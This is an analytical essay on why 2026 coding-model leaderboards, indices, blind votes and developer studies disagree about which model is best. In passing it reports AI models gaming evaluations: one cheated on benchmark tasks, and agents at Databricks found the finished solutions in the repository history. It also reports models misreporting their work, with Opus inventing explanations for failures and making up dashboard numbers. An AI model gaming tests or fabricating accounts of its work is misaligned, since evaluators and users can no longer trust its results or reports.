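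GPT-5.5 also kept its lead over Opus 4.8 when Datacurve changed the test setup. Version 1.1 kept the same tasks but graded each patch in a fresh container and removed some unreliable tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9 points and overtook Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 at xhigh went only from 12 points to 13.

### The same tasks under another grading rule

If chance doesn't explain the reversal, the cause is probably Senior SWE-Bench's requirement that code be tasteful, rather than a different kind of task. GPT-5.5 produced working code on more of the benchmark's tasks than Opus 4.8 did, by 17 percentage points (second column of the table), which is a larger lead than it had on DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 moved ahead only when the code also had to be tasteful. About 63% of its working solutions passed that stage, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's.

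So in early July, GPT-5.5's code worked more often than Opus 4.8's on both leaderboards. DeepSWE's tests check only what the program does, so people who expect to maintain the code have a reason to prefer the tasteful score, but people who want a script to run once do not.

The tasteful scores then changed on 30 July, when Ehrenberg moved to three runs per task and two judges. GPT-5.5 rose from 15.9% to 29.5%, and Opus 4.8's lead over it shrank from 9 points to 1. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of almost 14 points, because a score of 16% from one run of 88 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. The new judges weren't more lenient either, since Ehrenberg reports that they lowered scores by around 4% on average. One of them is GPT-5.4, which Ehrenberg added partly in case judges favor models from their own family. The task set also changed. The earlier ranking left out 12 of the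 100 tasks because a model had cheated on them successfully, while the new one left out only five. Ehrenberg made all these changes at once, so it's impossible to say which of them helped GPT-5.5.

The other half of the reversal was weak from the start. In the late-July table published by Snorkel AI (2026), Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 25.0% to 24.4%, or about half a task. After the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 4.8 by 4.2 points and tied for first place with Fable 5 and Opus 5 at 34.7%.

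That tie shows how much the choice of tasks can matter when models are close. Each of the three models solved 33 tasks, but they didn't all solve the same ones. Together they solved 55 different tasks, of which all three solved only 13, exactly two solved 18, and just one solved 24. Some of this variation is luck, since a model also solves different tasks when it repeats the benchmark. Still, a few more tasks like those that only GPT-5.6 Sol solved would have put it clearly in first place. Ehrenberg broke the tie by pass@3, which put Fable 5 first. GPT-5.6 Sol would have won easily on cost, because its output cost $0.99 per task, compared with $2.98 for Fable 5.

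The mix of task types can also decide the order. Senior SWE-Bench has two types of task: building new features, and investigating bugs or slow code. In early July, Fable 5's tasteful solve rate was almost 12 points above Opus 4.8's on features (45.0% against 33.3%), but only 4 points above it overall. Half of the published tasks are investigations. If the same is true of the private ones, Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead on investigations, and a benchmark with only investigations might have put it first. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many of each type a typical programmer does.

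Judging by their names and languages, few or none of DeepSWE's tasks resembled Luu's own work. Of the 79 tasks that separated GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8, four were in Rust, the only one of the benchmark's languages in which Luu gives agents anything difficult. One of those four was vaguely like something Luu had done in the past year. The 13-point lead is real, but it comes from tasks mostly unlike Luu's work.

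Luu makes a comparison with cycling. Miguel Indurain became a household name because the most famous race, the Tour de France, had much longer time trials in his day, which suited him. If the course had been different, only cycling fans would know him.

### How an index combines benchmarks

One answer to disagreement between benchmarks is to average them. The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis does this with equal weights for its three benchmarks, which is simple and open, but the weights still decide close cases. Here are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 again, with DeepSWE and the tasteful scores of 7 July combined in different proportions:

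| Weight on DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.3 | 38.6 | Opus 4.8 |
| 50% | 41.5 | 42.0 | Opus 4.8 |
| 60% | 46.6 | 45.4 | GPT-5.5 |

The top-ranked model changes at a weight of 53%. With the tasteful scores from 30 July, GPT-5.5 would rank first at any weight on DeepSWE above 11%.

A benchmark's effect on the order of models depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between their scores. Among equally weighted benchmarks, one that spreads models out therefore counts for more than one where they bunch together. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with version 2.0 and kept its weight at a third. In Cognition's tests of eight models, the best scored 10.7 points above the worst on the old version and 27.8 points above it on the new one. If the spread is similar in Artificial Analysis's own runs, FrontierCode's contribution to the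 gap between the top and bottom of the index rose from 3.6 points to 9.3.

Among the latest models, for example, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.5%, a difference of less than one task. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 8 points in Anthropic's table, where Carbon ran at only medium effort. Terminal-Bench therefore has almost no effect on the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon in the average.

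The components also change often. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. In June it replaced a set of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, and in October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode. According to the labs' own figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 6.7 points on DeepSWE and by 2.4 on FrontierCode 1.1. The October swap alone would have moved Fable 5.1 closer to GPT-6 Astra by 1.4 index points. Artificial Analysis advises comparing scores only within one version.

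A model's score also depends on how the index treats refusals. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security holes, and a lab's safety filters may stop the model from attempting them. Artificial Analysis retries a blocked run up to ten times and scores it as zero if it is still blocked. If the agent hands the task to another model, the finished run counts normally. Safety filters can therefore lower a model's score, but by no more than the share of runs they block.

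Some indexes include coding but mainly measure other things. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes an engineering index in which coding benchmarks make up 15% and knowledge of fields such as civil and electrical engineering makes up 30%.

### Indices that estimate ability

Epoch AI combines benchmarks with a statistical model in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, although Epoch AI runs the index independently. The model gives every language model one ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best fit all the published scores:

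expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A language model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for difficulty, so Epoch AI can compare two language models scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

The curve also weights score gaps differently from an average. For a given slope, going from 95% to 98% takes about the same increase in ability as going from 20% to 40%, but in an average the second improvement counts almost seven times as much. The curve's weighting is sensible if the last few tasks really are the hardest. On a benchmark with faulty tests, though, those 3 points may depend on luck or on the model having memorized the answers.

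Epoch AI fits the same statistical model to software benchmarks alone and to mathematics benchmarks alone. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI puts all the indices on one scale, so they can't show whether models improve faster in software or in mathematics. The domain scores can be noisy because they require only two benchmarks per model, while the general index requires four.

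In September, three measures of coding ability ranked GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 differently. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra had 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 in software. Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software is nearly as large as the 4-point overall gain from OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol (162), to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same score on the coding index of Artificial Analysis (2026) that month, and GPT-6 Astra was well ahead on DeepSWE.

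Other rankings come from votes. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers to the same request and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings *R* so that the chance of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

This is the same kind of curve as Epoch AI's, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. In September, GPT-6 Astra was rated about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks from Artificial Analysis. A 90-point lead means winning only about 63% of comparisons. The lead also depends on what is being compared. GPT-6 Astra's answers rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's for analysis but lower for presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led every model. A vote doesn't separate the two, and people judging code by the web page it produces can see whether the page looks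 good much more easily than whether the code is sound.

### How closely do the rankings agree?

Arguments about leaderboards tend to focus on first place, which is the part most exposed to noise. A rank correlation measures agreement over the whole list. Kendall's tau does this by taking every pair of models and checking whether two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

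Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if half of the model pairs are in opposite order, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.

Cognition tested eight models on both versions of FrontierCode. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between versions, so tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. The table adds other comparisons, calculated from the published scores. The Senior SWE-Bench figures are from November 2026, and the Rails figures come from Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework's own test of models on 21 tasks.

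| Rankings compared | Models | Pairs that swap, without ties | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 8 | 4 of 28 | 0.71 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, working and tasteful | 23 | 34 of 243 | 0.71 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 and Senior SWE-Bench, working | 6 | 0 of 15 | 1.00 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 and Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 |
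| Rails and Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 10 | 10 of 38 | 0.44 |

People had cited DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench against each other all summer, but the two rank the six models they share in the same order on working code. On tasteful solves, only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 swap places, and they are one point apart. DeepSWE scores for these six range from 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 70% for Fable 5, and rankings agree more easily when scores are this spread out. The rank correlation (tau) would be much lower for a list of only the current leaders.

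Even two benchmarks that measured the same ability would sometimes rank two models differently. Suppose the true gap between the models is one standard error. Each benchmark then gets the order right 84% of the time, so the benchmarks disagree 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). With a true gap of three standard errors, they disagree in fewer than one case in 300. A tau of 0.7 among closely matched models is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks test different skills.

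The Rails result may be an exception. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed 90% of its runs there, level with Fable 5 and above GPT-5.6 Sol's 84%. But it came last of eight on FrontierCode 2.0 and is 14 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Senior SWE-Bench. Kimi K3 accounts for five of the ten swaps, and tau rises to 0.62 without it. It may be good at Rails in particular, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only four runs out of 63. Most of the leading models also pass nearly all of the Rails tasks, so the scores barely distinguish them.

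Most of these comparisons cover ten models or fewer, and larger studies would be more useful. Such studies are hard to do because benchmark makers test different models at different effort settings. Snorkel AI's comparison is the largest here, with 23 models, but both of its rankings use the same tasks and the same runs, so their agreement is no evidence that the order would hold for other work.

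### Is a single number worth anything?

Luu calls summary scores "basically meaningless" to a user. Some reasonable benchmarks favor OpenAI's best models and others favor Anthropic's, so the choice of benchmarks determines which model comes first. A summary score would help only if its tasks matched the user's own in kind and proportion, and if the user had to choose one model for everything. Neither condition holds for Luu, who responds to any chart of summary scores with "show me the distribution". In Luu's own small tests, the models ranked roughly as they do on DeepSWE in one of the tasks to speed up code, and roughly as they do on Senior SWE-Bench in the task to write a card-game program.

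By contrast, Epoch AI's index assumes that models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, so a single ability explains much of the pattern in their scores. The November table from Senior SWE-Bench supports this when the gap between models is large. Each of its top six models beat all of the bottom ten on both working code and tasteful solves. No two models more than 13 points apart on tasteful solves were ranked in the opposite order on working code.

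Luu and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Luu accepts that "X is better than Y" can be right when the difference in capability is very large, and Epoch AI's own data show that a single number leaves something out. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software than their general score predicts. A difference that recurs over several generations isn't noise, and a general index hides it. An index is best used to sort models into broad groups. Luu's objection applies in full to the order within the top group, which is the part people argue about.

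One example is GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose eleven fields in which they expect the best models to earn the most money, including software engineering, chip design, finance and law, and left out fields such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published on 26 November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. The difference between first and second place is six of the 206 tasks, or about one standard error.

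Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters block some models, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either could be defended as the correct ranking, since a refusal makes a model less useful but not less intelligent. An OpenAI model comes first in both, but they call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering in the article's subtitle. A programmer who picked the overall winner would therefore get a model that the same benchmark rates poorly for programming.

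A model can also rank high in an index without being good enough for a job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

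## Do developers' experience and choices match the rankings?

Developers compare models on their own work, and their conclusions often contradict the leaderboards and each other. A personal report shows how a model did on one person's tasks. Spending shows that a product suited the buyer, but its tools and price may matter as much as the model. Blind votes show which result people prefer. Productivity studies show whether people get more done, but most compare AI with no AI rather than one model with another, so they can't check a ranking.

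### Contradictory reports about GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Reddit users disagreed about whether it was better than GPT-5.4. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* lists some of their claims. Some wrote that GPT-5.5 strayed from the task and overthought problems, which made it expensive. Others found it cheaper, either because it didn't get stuck fixing its own mistakes or because it worked well at a lower effort setting. Luu found support for each of these claims in three small tests. On a task to speed up code, GPT-5.4 got better results at a much lower cost. On a task to write a card-game program, GPT-5.5 was substantially better, and it did better and cost less at medium effort than at high.

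Even a test that closely resembles the work can mislead. Opus did much better than GPT on the card-game test, a single prompt that costs about $10 at xhigh effort. But when Luu directed both through a long project to build a game program that plays better than any human, GPT needed less correction. Opus kept inventing explanations for what had gone wrong. A handful of other people, including some who prefer Claude, told Luu they had noticed this too. Yet on a benchmark of how well models detect false information, Opus 4.8 scored 95% and the GPT models ranked below Qwen, Grok and Kimi. Luu suspects the benchmark measures something other than bad reasoning during debugging, but isn't sure.

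*The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes a similar split at SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx. The firm asked Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to build a new data dashboard and gave both an existing one as an example. Opus reproduced the example's homepage, which the request hadn't mentioned, and GPT-5.5 left it out. But GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. Opus made up many of its numbers and put Nvidia chips into charts about Google's chips. Some of the firm's engineers now start a project with Claude and switch to GPT-5.5 for bugs and difficult parts.

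These reports show what can happen, but they are poor evidence of which model is better overall, because most people try a model only a few times. On Luu's first speed-up task, GPT-5.5's runs varied by more than the average gap between the best and worst of the earlier GPT configurations. If every configuration varied that much, someone who ran those two once each would see the worst one win about a quarter of the time.

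People's opinions of a model can also be affected by which model they think they are using. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for models, told Luu that a typical mistake is to be amazed by a supposedly new model and then find out that the old one was still running.

Judging the code is hard too. *LLM Benchmark*, a developer's blog post, describes a test in which each model builds a small chat app. GPT-5.5's app first scored 96 points, but the developer reread the code more closely and found several defects, which lowered the score to 85. That 11-point correction was more than twice the spread between the seven best results, which ranged from 92 to 97.

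Differences in tasks and habits make impressions even harder to compare. Hua (2026) points out in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that developers who save their hardest jobs for the newest model will see it fail more often. SemiAnalysis's engineers found Claude better at guessing what a short request means, so someone used to Claude may write requests that are too vague for GPT-5.5 and conclude that GPT-5.5 is the weaker model.

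### Do buyers follow the rankings?

Luu argues that rankings can't have much influence on which models people choose. While GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best model, it beat the Opus models on most benchmarks, yet Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI also gave companies free use of its models, including months of it to Luu's employer, where most people still mainly used Claude.

GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE and on working code in Senior SWE-Bench, but it trailed on two well-known benchmarks. It scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 88.6% for Opus 4.8, in a June comparison by Digital Applied (2026), and it was almost 11 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro. A buyer who trusted those two benchmarks would have chosen Opus 4.8.

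The period when the choice was between GPT-5.5 and an Opus model was also short, lasting less than seven weeks from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to Fable 5's on 9 June. Sales over such a short time depend heavily on contracts and habits from earlier months, when, according to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI's coding models were not world class. Luu gives no revenue figures that would show whether growth changed after April.

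Before GPT-5.5, nearly all the engineers at SemiAnalysis used only Claude. By the time it was released, after a few weeks of early access, most were switching between the two. Kan and colleagues think the product around the model was holding OpenAI back. Many of their engineers wanted two features that Claude Code had and Codex lacked: a fast mode with a very long context, and the ability to move a session between laptop and phone. The engineers were even reluctant to move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which scored better on many benchmarks, because Opus 4.7 had no fast mode yet.

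Price probably doesn't explain Anthropic's growth. GPT-5.5 cost slightly more per token than Opus 4.7, but free use should have more than made up for that. Free use may have had little effect at Luu's company because developers rarely pay for their employer's tools, so a discount gives them no reason to switch.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much coding work a model does. Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from its predecessor, and Anthropic says this can increase token use by up to 35%. If the price per token is unchanged, the same work could bring in up to 35% more revenue.

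Direct counts of use also have gaps. Hua cites AIDev, a dataset of 7.7 million public pull requests by six coding agents up to March 2026, about a fifth of them from Claude Code. Searches for such pull requests rely on a line that the agent adds to the description. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests whose code changes named a Claude model, and more than a fifth lacked that line.

Even perfect sales data would be weak evidence for a ranking. Buyers' choices can depend on price and product as well as the model, and buyers who follow the ranking will agree with it whether or not it is accurate.

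### Blind votes on web apps

Arenas for code hide the models' names from voters. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, also runs Code Arena, where a person types a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode", tries the apps that two models build, and votes for one. The votes go into the kind of rating formula that Chatbot Arena uses. On an earlier version of the site, voters also saw apps with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so the votes reflected reliability as well as looks.

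By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models. Fable 5 was first with a rating of 1654, and it also led SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE that month. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 61 points behind. A gap of that size means voters would prefer Fable 5's app to GLM-5.2's only 59% of the time. Fable 5 cost about eleven times as much per token as GLM-5.2.

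The votes seem fairly consistent. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers voted again on 470 comparisons without knowing which models they were judging. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), automated tests of web apps picked the same winner as people in 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%). Six annotators had reviewed and corrected those votes, so agreement with ordinary votes would probably be lower. Still, on small web apps, tests seem to predict a person's vote about as well as another person's vote does.

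We learn much less from these arenas about other kinds of programming. Arena says voters consider design, taste and aesthetics as well as whether the app works. The votes are also based on short sessions. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) published 6,858 comparisons from Code Arena, keeping only those in which people had spent between one and ten minutes on the websites. A voter can find a broken button in that time but can't find out how hard the app will be to extend.

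An arena also needs many votes. In April 2026, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Coding* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, a score of 1577 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 1049. On the usual rating scale, that gap would mean the small model beats Sonnet 95% of the time, which is hard to believe. The ranking used only 726 votes, and the site lists 144 models, so each model appeared about ten times on average.

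### Blind votes in the editor

Some arenas run inside a code editor, so developers vote on suggestions for their own code. *Copilot Arena* showed developers two suggestions at a time and recorded which one they preferred, collecting over 11,000 votes on ten models. According to *Copilot Arena* (2025), the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, but 0.1 or less with most test-based benchmarks. With eight to ten models, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.35, so the true agreement with the benchmarks could have been considerably higher. The study also predates current coding agents.

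Cognition built a comparison of agents into its editor, Windsurf. Two agents with hidden names work on the same request side by side, the developer picks one result, and the session continues from there. Most arenas hide the faster model's result until both have finished, but according to Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, Windsurf users can vote as soon as the first result is good enough.

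This rule gives fast models a large advantage. In the first week, with 40,000 votes, Gemini 3 Pro did better at low effort than at high, and GPT-5.2 did better at low than at medium. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat GPT-5.2. Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, beat Haiku, and Cognition acknowledged that this might look self-serving. The preference for speed is reasonable, because a developer waiting at the screen loses time with a slow model, but speed matters much less for an agent that works overnight.

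Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) has the final ratings, from 30 June 2026. Another ranking from that month comes from Arena, which estimates how much each model improves an agent's performance in real user sessions. Arena assigns the models at random and measures signals such as task success, users' comments and recovery from tool errors. Its sessions don't appear to be limited to coding. The two rankings share six models. The table uses the high-effort results that Arena lists for the two GPT models:

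| Model | Cognition, rating | Place | Arena, estimated improvement | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,098 ±14 | 1 | 8.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,031 ±23 | 2 | 8.9% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,028 ±65 | 3 | −0.6% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,022 ±44 | 4 | 10.7% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 953 ±28 | 5 | −9.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 937 ±28 | 6 | 1.4% | 4 |

The two rankings put six of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.20. The lowest tau among the test-based rankings compared earlier was 0.44. Cognition's margins of error are too wide to separate three of those six pairs, but Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 is larger than chance would explain. Speed and the mix of tasks are both plausible reasons for the difference.

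Neither ranking clearly agrees or disagrees with the tests. Cognition's order of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 matches their order in Cursor's runs of SWE-bench Multilingual when the models had no access to published fixes. When they had access, Opus 4.6 came last of the three. But the three models scored within 3 points of each other in both setups, so the tests barely distinguish them.

### Trials of AI against no AI

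Votes show which result people like but don't measure whether it helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR that measured whether AI helped developers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task had an even chance of being assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each task took, including changes after review.

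The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers wrongly believed that AI had helped them, and their estimate afterwards was off by 39 percentage points, so they would probably not notice a difference of a few percent between two models.

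The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools and experienced developers working in projects they knew well. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

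METR considers these results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some also ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten most. This fits METR's concern that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most.

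Developers' own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the results of the first trial in mind. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three larger field experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, in which people with AI completed 26% more tasks.

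All these trials compare AI with no AI, so none of them can confirm or refute a ranking of models. The change among METR's ten returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, doesn't measure the improvement in models either, because other things also changed. The original group was larger, developers had since moved to agents such as Claude Code, METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the tasks were probably different.

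An older trial did compare models. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 243 participants, most of them students, to one of seven models or none. They had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could, and hidden tests checked their solutions. People with higher-scoring models were more productive, mainly because they finished tasks faster, but the gains were not proportional to the differences in benchmark scores. People accepted suggestions more often from models they found more helpful, but acceptance rates did not match how well people performed. This mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about blind votes. The strongest model in the trial, though, was GPT-4o, and people used it through a chat window, not as an agent.

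### The 19 days without Fable 5

The best recent evidence on models comes from the suspension of Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend it for all customers until 1 July. Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment, because the developers and their projects stayed the same while the model changed.

Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Claude Code can record which model helped with a pull request, so Hua could see that most of the work moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone on the same day, such as a holiday.

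With access to Fable 5, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within seven days (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). Where SWE-Bench Pro scores were available for both the old and new models, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher.

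These results rule out a dramatic effect on merging, but the study's title goes further. In the sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows only that the developer was satisfied. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Some of the other 5.5% were probably changes that the developer no longer wanted, which no model could have gotten merged. The suspension result also leaves room for a sizable effect. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers failed to merge about 7% of their pull requests within a week, so a gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 prevented more than half of those failures.

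Merges also don't show how long a developer spent on a change or how difficult it was. Hua looked for signs of harder work after the upgrades, such as longer descriptions or more new features, but found none. Automated checks on the code failed about as often as before.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over work that the older model could already do. This fits what SemiAnalysis's engineers reported in April, that most everyday tasks succeeded and their complaints were about style, design and speed. If that is right, a leaderboard can correctly rank models on hard problems and still predict little about an ordinary week, because few of the week's tasks are hard enough to separate the models. Hua mentions two studies that did find gains from newer models, one of contributions to Python projects and one of assigned tasks, but neither followed the same developers on work they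 had chosen themselves.

The study also shows how a leaderboard based on real work can mislead. Hua pooled all public pull requests that named Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 on seven Wednesdays in July and August. Developers had merged 91.7% of the Opus 4.8 requests and 89.2% of the Fable 5 requests, a statistically significant lead for Opus 4.8, which has the lower benchmark scores. When Hua compared requests from the same developer and project, the lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points and was no longer significant, so much of the difference came from which developers used each model and on which projects.

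Many of the 297 developers didn't go back to Fable 5 after the suspension. Its share of their pull requests fell from 82% in its first three days to 27% in the two weeks after it returned. The 27% figure is somewhat too low, because a third of the later pull requests had no model name, mostly due to one developer's custom text. Among those that had one, Fable 5's share was about 41%. The drop doesn't show that developers liked Fable 5 less, because until 7 July subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

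### The model that developers actually get

Developers' experience can also differ from a ranking because they aren't using the system the evaluator tested. In spring 2026, users accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening Opus 4.6, which Anthropic denied. On 23 April it published an incident report on three faults that had affected nearly all users of Claude Code. Kan and colleagues date the faults to 4 March to 7 April, 26 March to 10 April, and 16 to 20 April, so at least one was present on 43 of the 48 days from 4 March to 20 April. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had independently noticed a problem.

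Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day the third fault began. Anyone who compared the new model's first days with Opus 4.6 in March was comparing two faulty products. Hua suggests that the third fault may be one reason merge rates fell after the move to Opus 4.7. Scores from a leaderboard that runs Claude in mini-SWE-agent would probably not have reflected faults in Claude Code.

Default settings cause a similar mismatch even when there is no fault. Kan and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.7 used fewer tools by default than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic advised raising the effort setting to xhigh or max. Many leaderboards test at those settings, so a developer who keeps the default may be using a noticeably weaker system than the one ranked.

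Developers may also be using a different model from the one its name suggests. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a separate, weaker model that OpenAI trained to imitate GPT-5.3 and runs on different chips, though it sounds like a faster mode of GPT-5.3-Codex. A provider can also update the model behind a general name, as *LLM Benchmark* warns, so two tests a week apart may use different versions. When Fable 5's safety filter stops a request, Opus 4.8 can take over, as it did in some of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs. Developers who work on security software may see this more often than those who build web shops.

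Developers may not know afterwards which model wrote which code. Hua compared the model named in 138 pull requests with the records of individual code changes from the day before onward. The named model appeared in those records at least 96% of the time, but in the week after an upgrade, 43% also listed another model.

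## How can a team rank models on its own code?

Developers' impressions and blind votes are weak guides to which model will do best in a particular repository. A company can test models directly because its code history contains many finished changes, many of them with tests.

### What Databricks found

The data software company Databricks published a ranking of coding agents in July 2026, based on its own codebase of several million lines. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* that they picked recent, human-written merged changes that touched only a few modules and had good tests. They rewrote each description to state the problem and any constraints but not the solution, set the tests aside, and had each agent attempt the change. The build system then ran every test that depended on the changed files. Staff checked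 each task by hand and rewrote some of the tests, including one that required an exact string.

Some early scores looked suspiciously high because agents had found the finished change in the project history. Databricks now disconnects the working copy from the repository during each run.

The results fall into three groups, with the ranges given in The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*:

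| Pass rate | Models include |
|---|---|
| 82% to 90% | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, in certain configurations |
| 71% to 82% | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| 51% to 60% | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Databricks calls GLM 5.2 statistically tied with Opus 4.8, but on the 21 tasks of the Rails benchmark, Opus 4.8 passed 79% of its runs and GLM 5.2 passed 67%, according to Ruby on Rails (2026). Databricks also puts both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in its top group, whereas public leaderboards had put them well apart, though not always in the same order.

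One likely reason is that most of the work isn't very hard. Databricks classed only 12% of its engineers' requests to agents as highly complex. If the benchmark has the same mix, a model that scores 20 points lower than another on the hardest tasks and the same on the rest would score 2.4 points lower overall. Databricks doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, so readers can't tell how much the "tied" models might differ.

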